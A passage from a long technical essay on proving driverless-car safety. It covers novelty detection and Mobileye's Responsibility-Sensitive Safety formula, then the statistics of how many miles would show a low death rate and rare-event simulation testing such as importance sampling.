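| Average distance between false alarms | Unfamiliar scenes caught by the 95% detector | Unfamiliar scenes caught by the 99% detector |
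|---|---|---|
| 0.7 miles | 50% | 83% |
| 7 miles | 22% | 58% |
| 1,000 miles | 2% | 15% |

If engineers allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 miles, even the stronger detector would miss about six in seven unfamiliar scenes.

That is the result of a single check, and a detector can do better by adding up evidence over several. A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log[*g*(*x*ₜ) / *f*(*x*ₜ)])

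Here *x*ₜ is the latest measurement, *f* is how likely that measurement would be in familiar conditions, and *g* is how likely it would be in unfamiliar ones. The alarm sounds when *S* passes a set level. *S* soon falls back after one odd reading but keeps rising during a run of them.

Nobody knows *g* for a situation nobody has imagined. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured the effect of not knowing *g* on a detector for software that predicts other road users' paths. The detector took an average of 8.2 steps to raise the alarm when it had the correct *g*, and 12.4 when *g* was unknown. The share of pairs it ranked correctly fell from 95% to 89.5%, while the false-alarm rate stayed about the same. At ten steps a second, a car going 25 mph would travel about 45 feet in 12.4 steps.

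An alarm is useful only if the car can then respond safely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system by Musau and colleagues that calculates which states a learned controller could reach in the next few moments. If any of them is unsafe, a separate safety controller takes over. But the takeover may come too late. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that predicted when the car would become unable to complete its task. Among the failures that remained, the fallback started but could not recover in 30, often in dense traffic, while detection was late or missing in only 9.

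The best first response to an alarm is probably to slow down slightly. Slowing by a few miles an hour does little harm if the alarm is false, and in the Santa Monica collision, slowing by about 1 mph would have been enough to avoid hitting the girl. Engineers can tolerate many more false alarms if each one makes the car ease off the accelerator rather than stop.

### Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

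A car doesn't need to know what is in front of it to keep a safe distance from it. That is the attraction of explicit safety rules. In 2017 three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of them called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five pieces of common sense:

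- don't hit anyone from behind
- don't cut in recklessly
- don't insist on your right of way
- be careful where you can't see far
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another

They then turn these into formulas that software can check, whatever method produced the driving plan.

The simplest formula gives the following distance that is safe even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react and, in the worst case, speeds up during that time. Let *v* be the rear car's speed, *u* the front car's speed, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b* the weakest braking it will apply once it reacts, and *B* the hardest braking expected of the front car, with *B* greater than *b*.

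1. During the response time, the rear car covers *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ², and its speed rises to *v* + *a*ρ.
2. It then brakes to a stop over a further (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*.
3. Meanwhile the front car stops after *u*² / 2*B*.

The gap has to make up the difference:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

If this is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Once the cars are going at the same speed, the front one slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

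Suppose both cars are doing 30 mph, which is 44 feet per second, and the rear car takes half a second to respond. During that time it accelerates at 10 feet per second squared (*a*). It then brakes at 16 (*b*), while the front car brakes at 24 (*B*). The rear car covers 23 feet before it brakes and 75 feet while braking, and the front car takes 40 feet to stop, so the safe distance is 23 + 75 − 40 = 58 feet. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, closer to a human driver's, it would be 146 feet.

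If the gap becomes too short, for example because another car cuts in, RSS requires that after the response time the rear car brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that obeys this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

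The proof holds only if other drivers behave as it assumes. If the front car braked at 32 feet per second squared instead of 24, the rear car would need 68 feet. With only 58, it would hit the stopped car at about 12 mph in the worst case, so the rule would still have prevented most of the harm. Designers could assume a higher *B*, but the car would then leave a larger gap. If *B* were infinite, the car would assume that the one ahead could stop instantly and keep 98 feet away, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because choosing them means deciding how much bad driving a careful driver should expect.

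RSS also assumes that the software perceives the car's surroundings correctly. If the front car were doing 20 mph and the software took it to be doing 30, the car would keep a distance of 58 feet when it needed 80. If the software missed the front car, it would not apply the formula at all. The formula also doesn't cover floodwater, a closed lane or a police officer's raised hand, since none of these is a vehicle to follow. And RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that is hemmed in by motorway traffic and can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

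### Redundancy and shared failures

To protect against errors in perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. If two subsystems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that defeat both. Then:

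chance that both fail in an hour ≈ β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*²

If β is 1%, the first term is 1 in a million and the second is about 1 in 100 million. The pair fails about once in a million hours, a hundred times the rate given by the simple calculation, and nearly all of those failures have a shared cause. American drivers average one death every three million hours or so. If every double failure killed someone, this car would cause deaths about three times as often as they do.

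A third channel would not help if the same causes made it fail too. Making each channel ten times as reliable would make the pair only about ten times as reliable, whereas two independent channels would become a hundred times as reliable. To limit shared failures to 1 in 100 million, β would have to be 0.01%.

Engineers would also struggle to measure β. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one death per billion hours, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate the sensing. Two independent channels could average a billion hours between double failures if each failed about once in 32,000 hours. The recordings would then contain about three failures of each channel, enough for a rough check of its failure rate. But if 1% of those failures were shared, the recordings would contain an average of only 0.03 shared failures. Engineers would almost certainly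 find none, even though the true rate of double failures would be more than 300 times the target.

Learned channels are especially likely to share failures because they are often trained on recordings of the same drives. If no recording shows a person lying in the road, a camera network and a lidar network may both fail to recognise one, even though the sensors work differently. Labels can also spread errors. When engineers label lidar data by copying the objects that camera software has found, any object the software missed is also unlabelled in the lidar data.

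Waymo's separate layer for checking planned paths may also fail in the same situations as the planner. Waymo calls the layer independent, but says the part of its foundation model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them.

A channel that works differently is more likely to fail at different times. For example, a simple program could brake for any solid object that lidar measures in the car's path, without trying to name it, so it would not need training examples of mattresses to brake for one. It would also cause false alarms by braking for some things that a car can safely drive over. Extra sensors would not have kept the Waymo car out of the San Antonio flood, because the car had already detected the water.

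### Stopping, and why it is not always safe

When every other protection fails, the usual fallback is for the car to stop. This works well on a quiet street, because a driver following at 25 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs just under 100 feet to stop, and can normally see that far.

A stationary car in a freeway lane is much more dangerous. At 65 mph, the same driver needs about 430 feet to stop. If a bend or fog hides the stopped car until the driver is 300 feet away, the driver will hit it at about 43 mph. Stopping is also dangerous on a railway crossing, in rising water or beside a burning vehicle. Pulling over avoids some of these dangers, but the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian because it pulled over when it should have stayed still.

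The car has to understand its surroundings to choose a safe fallback, even when it has reason to doubt that it does. To pull over, for example, it must find a gap in the next lane and an empty space beyond it. If the fallback uses the same cameras, map and software as normal driving, the fault that triggered it may make it fail too. A simpler, independent system could at least stop the car in its lane. Designers could make that less dangerous by keeping the car off roads where stopping in a lane would be likely to kill someone.

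### Remote assistance

A stopped car can request help from a remote operator. This is a strong defence against strange situations, because a person already knows what a street party or a film set is. But remote assistance takes seconds at best, so it works only where the car can safely wait. It also has the same weaknesses as novelty detection, because software that misreads a scene with high confidence will not send a request.

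Relying on staff to answer cars' questions can fail when too many cars ask at once, as in the San Francisco power cut, or when a worker gives the wrong answer, as with the school bus in Austin. A large fleet will get wrong answers regularly. If 4,000 cars each asked five questions a day and staff got one in 1,000 wrong, the fleet would get 20 wrong answers a day. Better staff training would reduce that number, but not to zero. Designers can do more by ensuring that one wrong answer is not enough to cause harm, for example by making the car obey its own rules about buses, people and following distances even when it acts on advice.

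### Narrowing the operational design domain

The surest way to stop a car from mishandling a situation is to keep the car away from it. Companies can do this quickly, before they know how to repair the software. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo began limiting driving near likely floods through weather controls and map changes, according to the recall report that NHTSA (2026) published.

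Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November was a cruder version of the same defence. It suspended freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, so it can still collect examples of roadworks while a person is there to catch mistakes. This was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had taken its cars off freeways, as Dnistran noted in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. A restriction protects people only while it lasts, and once a company lifts it, their safety depends on whether the repair works.

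A restriction also works better when the car can easily tell where it applies. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce with a map, but a ban on flooded roads requires a forecast of where water will collect. Waymo's cars entered flooded areas again in May despite the limits the company had set in April. Nobody can write a restriction for a danger that nobody has thought of, but a car kept to a narrow domain, such as dry weather at 25 mph, will meet fewer such dangers and do less damage when it meets one.

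Restrictions lower the failure rate of driverless cars by leaving difficult miles to human drivers, so they do much less to end road deaths. When Waymo stopped driving on freeways, many of its passengers presumably made the same trips with a human driver. Others may have taken a driverless car on a longer route through city streets, past more junctions and more pedestrians.

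## How many miles would prove a low death rate

The death rate of cars with these protections is unknown. Deaths are so rare per mile that even a perfect car would have to drive an enormous distance before counting deaths could show that its death rate was low.

### The zero-failure test

Suppose that fatal events happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, which statisticians call a Poisson process. In a very short stretch of *d* miles, the chance of no event is 1 − *rd*. A drive of *n* miles contains *n*/*d* such stretches, so the chance of no event on the whole drive is (1 − *rd*)^(*n*/*d*). As the stretches get shorter, this approaches:

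chance of no fatal event in *n* miles = e^(−*rn*)

A deathless record is evidence against a rate *r* if a car with that rate would rarely have produced it. The usual standard, 95% confidence, takes "rarely" to mean 5% of the time:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

The table applies this to the American death rate of 2025 and to lower rates. The last column uses the pace of the largest fleet, Waymo's, which the company said in June drives more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026).

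| Rate to rule out | Deathless miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | 272 million | 16 months |
| A tenth of that | 2.7 billion | 13 years |
| A hundredth of that | 27 billion | 130 years |
| One death a year in the whole United States | 10 trillion | 48,000 years |

If Waymo's mileage grew fivefold along with its planned fleet, it would drive 2.7 billion miles in under three years. The 10 trillion miles in the last row equal all the driving Americans do in three years, so no fleet could cover that distance before taking over the country's driving.

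The 95% describes how strict the test is, not the probability that a car that passes is safer than average. A car exactly as deadly as the average would pass one time in 20. Good cars can also fail. A car exactly ten times safer than average would have a 74% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, but only a 5% chance of driving 2.7 billion. A car has to be considerably more than ten times safer to have a good chance of proving that it is ten times safer.

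### The RAND study of 2016

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a report from RAND, an American research organisation. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used 2013 rates for human drivers to ask three questions about how many miles a driverless fleet would need to drive.

| Question | For deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | For reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
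|---|---|---|
| How many miles without a failure would show a rate no higher than this? | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| How many miles would measure such a rate to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| How many miles would show a 20% improvement on it? | 11 billion | 161 million |

The 275 million is the zero-failure test. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes far longer because the fleet has to have about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, and at the human rate those take 8.8 billion miles to occur. For the improvement, let *r*₀ be the human rate and *r*₁ the lower rate of the driverless cars:

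*n* = *r*₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*r*₀ − *r*₁)]²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is 20% better an 80% chance of passing. Without the 0.842, the required distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the better car would fail the test half the time. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so smaller improvements take many more miles to show. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

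Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any existing fleet they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. It would cover about 22 million miles a year, so driving the three distances they calculated for deaths would take about 12.5, 400 and 500 years. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars.

Some of their other assumptions made the task look easier than it is. They treated the human rate as exactly known and fixed, although they noted that it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. NHTSA estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the zero-failure test from 272 million miles to 294 million. They also used the average for all vehicles on all American roads, including motorcycles, which is a poor match for taxis on city streets.

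The choice of 100 cars has attracted more criticism. On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the study was about whether to allow mass operation in the first place, not whether a fleet already operating on a large scale has proved safe enough. He compared this with aviation, where regulators know that most large airliners have had few accidents, but have to decide at certification whether a new type will be an exception.

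Waymo's cars now drive nearly ten times as many miles a year as RAND's imaginary fleet, and they had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, put the total at more than 300 million autonomous miles in late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). One company took a few years to cover a distance that looked impossible in 2016. But the cars drove those miles on public roads, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to let them start.

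### Applying the test to Waymo's fatal crashes

The zero-failure test no longer applies directly to Waymo, because its cars have been in fatal crashes. The general version, for *k* events, finds the largest expected number of events *m* that would still give a 5% chance of seeing *k* or fewer:

e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + … + *m*ᵏ/*k*!) = 0.05

Dividing *m* by the miles driven gives the upper limit on the rate.

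| Fatal events seen | Upper limit on expected events | Upper limit per 100 million miles, after 271.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.86 |

Two of the known fatal crashes, in San Francisco and Tempe, happened within those miles. That makes the best estimate of Waymo's rate 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with an upper limit of 2.32. The upper limit is slightly above the human rate in the IIHS study, which was 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles (one per 45 million), so the record does not quite show an improvement.

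With two fatal crashes, the fleet would pass at 6.30 × 45 million = 284 million miles, which it presumably reached in July. But the Dallas crash in August brought the count to three, which raises the required distance to 349 million miles. The fleet should reach that around the turn of the year if no further fatal crash is added to the count. A company that recalculated this every week and announced the result as soon as it was favourable would have more than a 5% chance of a false pass, because it would have many chances to pass by luck.

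A large improvement is still much easier to prove than RAND's examples suggest. If Waymo's true fatal-crash rate were 80% below the human rate, its fleet would have an 87% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes in 284 million miles, compared with a 12% chance if its rate were only 20% below.

### Deaths, crashed vehicles and crashes the software caused

The comparison above counts vehicles in fatal crashes for both driverless and human-driven cars. The national figure of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles would be the wrong benchmark because it counts deaths instead of vehicles. When two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicles in fatal crashes.

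Counting deaths causes two more problems. If a crash kills four people, their deaths are not independent events, so the limits in the table apply to fatal crashes, not deaths. Waymo also points out that the number of people hurt per mile would fall as its fleet grew, even if each car crashed just as often. More of its crashes would involve two Waymo cars, so the same number of injured people would be spread over more of the fleet's miles.

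If only crashes caused by the ADS count, the upper limit on Waymo's rate falls from 2.32 to 1.10 per 100 million miles, because no known death has resulted from a mistake by its software. The human benchmark must fall too, because it includes crashes that someone else caused. If human drivers caused half the fatal crashes they were in, their rate would be 1.1, the same as Waymo's limit. The true share is probably higher, since in a single-vehicle crash there is no other driver to blame. The record therefore only just supports the claim that Waymo's cars cause fewer fatal crashes than human drivers do. Comparing Waymo's zero with all six crashes expected from human drivers would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

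A limit of 1.10 is also far too high to show that the software hardly ever kills. At that rate, software that did all the country's driving would cause about 36,000 fatal crashes a year. The true rate is probably far lower, but the count of deaths can't show that yet.

A count by cause also depends on someone's judgement, and with so few events a single decision matters. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 72 of them someone else had run into the Waymo. It also describes an October 2025 crash that is much harder to classify. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles passed it safely. A little over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke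 through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

Two people in the truck complained of back pain. If one of them had died, Waymo's comparison would have left the crash out because nothing touched Waymo's car. A count by cause would have depended on whether the analyst blamed the SUV's driver or the car parked in a freeway lane. Attributing one such death to the ADS would raise the upper limit from 1.10 to 1.75.

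### Very low failure rates in software

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing becomes impractical as the target failure rate gets lower. One is by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and the other is by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers in London. Both papers are about systems such as aircraft controls, for which engineers wanted failure rates as low as one per billion hours.

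The zero-failure test requires three billion hours without a failure to show a rate of one failure per billion hours. A thousand copies of the system running day and night would take about 340 years to reach that total. Mobileye's researchers proposed the same rate for driverless cars, one death per billion hours. At 30 mph, showing it would take 90 billion miles without a death, or more than 400 years at Waymo's present pace.

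Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy does not reduce the testing needed. Engineers could test two programs separately, each to a much easier standard, and multiply their failure rates. But the multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and checking this precisely enough would take as much testing as measuring the low failure rate directly. Shared failures create the same difficulty for cameras and lidar.

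Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a period of safe operation should change someone's mind about a system's safety. Strigini recalls that, for commercial aircraft, they found the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence people already had in a rate of one accident per billion hours. They also doubted that the other evidence people relied on could justify claiming that rate.

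A simple case shows how little a clean record promises. Imagine someone who starts out regarding every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After *n* miles without a death, the plausibility of a rate *r* is proportional to e^(−*rn*). Averaging over all rates gives:

chance of another *n* deathless miles = ∫e^(−2*rn*) d*r* / ∫e^(−*rn*) d*r* = 1/2

Someone who initially considered every death rate equally plausible, and then learned only that Waymo's software had caused no deaths in 271 million miles, should expect an even chance that it will cause at least one in the next 271 million. That forecast is too pessimistic for most purposes, because hardly anyone considers very high rates as plausible as low ones, but a more optimistic forecast has to be based on something other than the miles.

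### Software updates and new cities

All these calculations also assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to setting out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe, counts test miles towards a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. Every new version therefore needs some road testing of its own. Waymo's school-bus fault shows why, since the cars had obeyed the school-bus law until an update in August 2025.

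The rule, applied literally, would leave very little evidence about deaths. If Waymo released a major new version every two months (an invented interval), each version would drive about 35 million miles before the next replaced it. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper limit for one version would be 8.6 per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate.

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases. It argues that dividing them up would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that researchers studying automatic braking routinely pool several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes Waymo's cars have avoided so far, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how the next release will perform. Waymo treats that as a separate question and answers it with other tests before release.

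The places where the cars drive also change. In October 2026 alone, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, began serving the Las Vegas airport, and added nearly 250 square miles across five areas. None of those cities is among the five places where the 271.3 million miles were driven, but two of the expanded areas, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, are.

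Waymo's best reply is that its injury record has held steady through earlier changes of this kind. Waymo reported in June that its cars in Atlanta, a new city with its own road layout, had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over their first 5.4 million miles. That is good evidence that ordinary driving skill transfers, but much weaker evidence about the worst crashes. Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers, but average human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

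Developers could also project a trend, for example in how often safety drivers take over from the software during tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider such projections useful for planning but unsuitable for decisions about safety. One reason, given in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, is that reliability doesn't have to improve with every version even if the overall trend is upward.

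Strigini accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but he still finds the calculation useful because it describes the best case. If a company's miles would not support its claim even if nothing changed, they don't support it when the software and the streets keep changing.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car goes on the road, its developers have checked the design, tested the parts and run simulations. The zero-failure test doesn't use this evidence, but Bayesian inference can. The inference starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate is before the driving begins, and updates that prior as the miles accumulate.

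A full prior assigns a plausibility to every possible death rate, including many for which nobody has evidence. With few or no deaths to outweigh them, these guesses can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for only one judgement, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". Infinitely many priors fit that judgement. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

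Let ε be the goal, θ the initial confidence that the car meets it, and *p* the rate that the company wants to rule out. If no deaths occur, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above *p*. After *n* deathless miles:

confidence that the rate is at most *p* = θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)]

In Zhao and colleagues' example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is to be a hundred times safer. Suppose the developers are 90% confident of having met it. After 69 million deathless miles, a car at the goal would have had a 99% chance of such a record, and a car no better than human drivers a 47% chance. The confidence is then:

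(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 95%

So strong earlier evidence reduces the required distance from RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million, while weak evidence that gives only 10% initial confidence increases it to 476 million. The table gives results from the same formula for other cases.

| Initial confidence in the goal | Deathless miles to be 95% sure of beating the human rate | Deathless miles to be 95% sure of beating a tenth of it | Confidence in beating a tenth of it after 271 million deathless miles |
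|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 billion | 13% |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 billion | 57% |
| 90% | 69 million | 760 million | 92% |

Starting from even odds, the method gives almost the same distance as RAND's test. The last column, for the claim that a car is ten times safer than human drivers, matters most for ending road deaths. There, 271 million miles without a death raise confidence in the claim by only two to seven percentage points. Nearly all of the final confidence was there before the test driving began, as Littlewood and Strigini had found for aircraft.

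The initial confidence therefore needs good evidence, and 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a bold claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on simple safety monitors that contain no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similar systems with similar evidence later proved sound. Waymo's unsuccessful attempts to fix how its cars handle roadworks and school buses would presumably count against very high initial confidence.

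Earlier evidence that a car meets a safety goal can't support a stricter claim, however good that evidence is. Someone who is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers can never use this method to conclude that it is a thousand times safer, no matter how far it drives.

Even if a company starts with high confidence in its car, a single death raises the required distance, by the same method, from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the worst prior assumes that a car that met its goal would be almost perfect, with one death in a million billion miles, so the death points strongly to the 10% chance that the car missed the goal. The 1.6 billion figure depends heavily on how close to perfect the car is allowed to be, but an increase makes sense because evidence that the design may be wrong does more damage to a safety claim that relies more on the design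 being right.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much earlier miles count after an update. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the developers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no miles of its own. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, which would take Waymo's fleet around five weeks. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, or ten months.

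More driving by the old version barely helps in the last case. Even if the old version had driven 271 million miles without a death, the new version would still need about 160 million by the same formula. The old miles show that the old software was safe, but the developers are unsure about what they changed. To reduce that doubt before the new version carries anyone, they have to test the change itself, which in practice means a lot of simulated driving.

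## Testing rare events in simulation

A simulator can test a new software version over far more miles than a fleet could drive, without endangering anyone. But if simulated traffic is as safe as real traffic, deaths are just as rare in it.

Suppose a failure has probability *P* in each trial. In *N* trials, engineers will see about *NP* failures, and chance makes that count vary by about √(*NP*). The relative error *e* is therefore about 1/√(*NP*), which gives:

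*N* ≈ 1 / (*e*²*P*)

Estimating *P*, the probability of failure, with an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If *P* is 1 in 100 million, close to the chance of a death in an average mile of American driving, it takes 10 billion trials to see 100 failures. If each trial is one mile, that is about the same as the 8.8 billion miles in the RAND study. A car ten times safer would need 100 billion miles.

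### Importance sampling

Engineers can avoid most of this work by making simulated traffic more dangerous than real traffic and then correcting for the difference. This method is importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a particular drive *x* in ordinary traffic, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the more dangerous traffic. The engineers draw *n* drives from *q* and weight each crash by *p*/*q*:

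*P* ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *f* is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. If *q* makes a certain crash 1,000 times as common, each such crash counts for a thousandth as much, so the extra crashes don't bias the average.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once in a million drives, and the software crashes in 1% of those cases. *P* is then 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that under *q*, half of the drives have a forced cut-in and the other half have ordinary traffic. The weight of a cut-in drive is 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002.

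| | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drives | 10 billion | 20,000 |
| Dangerous cut-ins | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.000002 |
| Estimate of *P* | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

Both estimates have an error of about 10%, but the second takes 500,000 times fewer drives.

The danger is that *q* reflects what its designers expect to go wrong. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a broken-down lorry, also once in a million drives, and the car hits 3% of these pedestrians. The true *P* is now 4 in 100 million. Only the 10,000 ordinary drives can include the pedestrian, so the chance of seeing even one such crash is about 3 in 10,000. Nearly every time, the engineers would report 1 in 100 million, a quarter of the true figure, with the same small error as before. If the crash did appear, its weight of 2 would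 push the estimate to about 2,500 times the true figure, and these rare overestimates are why the method is still right on average.

A good *q* is harder to find for a long drive with many road users, because the weight is a product of one ratio for each vehicle at each moment. If each step multiplied the variance by just 1.1, 100 steps would multiply it by nearly 14,000. Liu and Feng say this exponential growth is why most such tests cover only short scenes with a few vehicles. To limit the growth, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) proposes interfering only rarely. If one vehicle departs from normal driving at a few chosen moments, every other ratio in the product stays at exactly 1.

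*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an alternative called subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, such as a close approach, then a closer one, then a crash. An event with a chance of 1 in 100 million can be split into eight stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before. If the runs at each stage were independent, about 7,200 runs per stage, or 58,000 in all, would estimate the event's probability with an error of 10%.

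### The experiments of 2018 and 2023

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used importance sampling on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Five cars imitated drivers recorded in real traffic there. The sixth was driven by one of the two research networks under test, one using lidar and the other mainly a camera. A search program repeatedly picked out the most dangerous runs and shifted the sampling distribution *q* towards them. The program learned to box in the tested car and to make the cars behind it 20% faster.

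This method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous moments as plain sampling. That is useful, but even a 20-fold gain would only reduce 10 billion trials to 500 million.

Five years later, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*, reported far larger gains. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding cars to decide when to make a dangerous move and which one to make. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task because of the curse of rarity. The dense version deletes the harmless moments of driving and joins up the rest. On the simpler task, it removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes.

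The table shows how many test drives they needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Test | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

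The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. It drove on an empty track while a computer fed simulated traffic into its software, so crashes with that traffic caused no damage. Nobody could have run 25 million test drives on a track, so the plain-sampling figures for the tracks must be calculations. For the simulated highway, however, the researchers ran 234 million ordinary drives as a check, and the weighted crash rates agreed with them. That supports the weighting, though both sets of drives used the same traffic model.

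They also found a bad *q*. One way of training the traffic made the estimated crash rate too low, even though it produced more and more crashes, which looked like progress. They solved this by using a fixed policy to collect the training data.

### Newer tests of Autoware and a commercial truck

The Michigan group has since tested Autoware Universe, a newer version of the same software, over about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's urban test track. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

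The test also found faults that the researchers had not specified in advance. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light to yield to a car facing a red one, because its forecasts did not account for traffic lights.

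Autoware is research software, so the result can't be applied to Waymo's cars. It is also a weak test of the method, because at one crash every 330 miles, plain sampling would reach an error of 10% in about 33,000 simulated miles. The experiment doesn't show that importance sampling can measure a rate of one death in a billion miles. The simulated traffic also chose its dangerous moves partly by estimating what would make a human driver crash. Software that fails in situations people handle easily could need a different *q*.

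Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried a harder target, the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In a simulated motorway cut-in, they added errors to the truck's measurement of where the other vehicle was. Random errors caused no crash in 2,000 runs, which still leaves room for a failure rate of about 1 in 670 at 95% confidence. They then tried two search methods for 300 runs each:

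- Adaptive stress testing, which trains a network to choose harmful errors, caused a crash in about 95% of runs. The crashes tended to follow a single pattern, and the errors behind them were extremely improbable under the researchers' own model of sensor noise.
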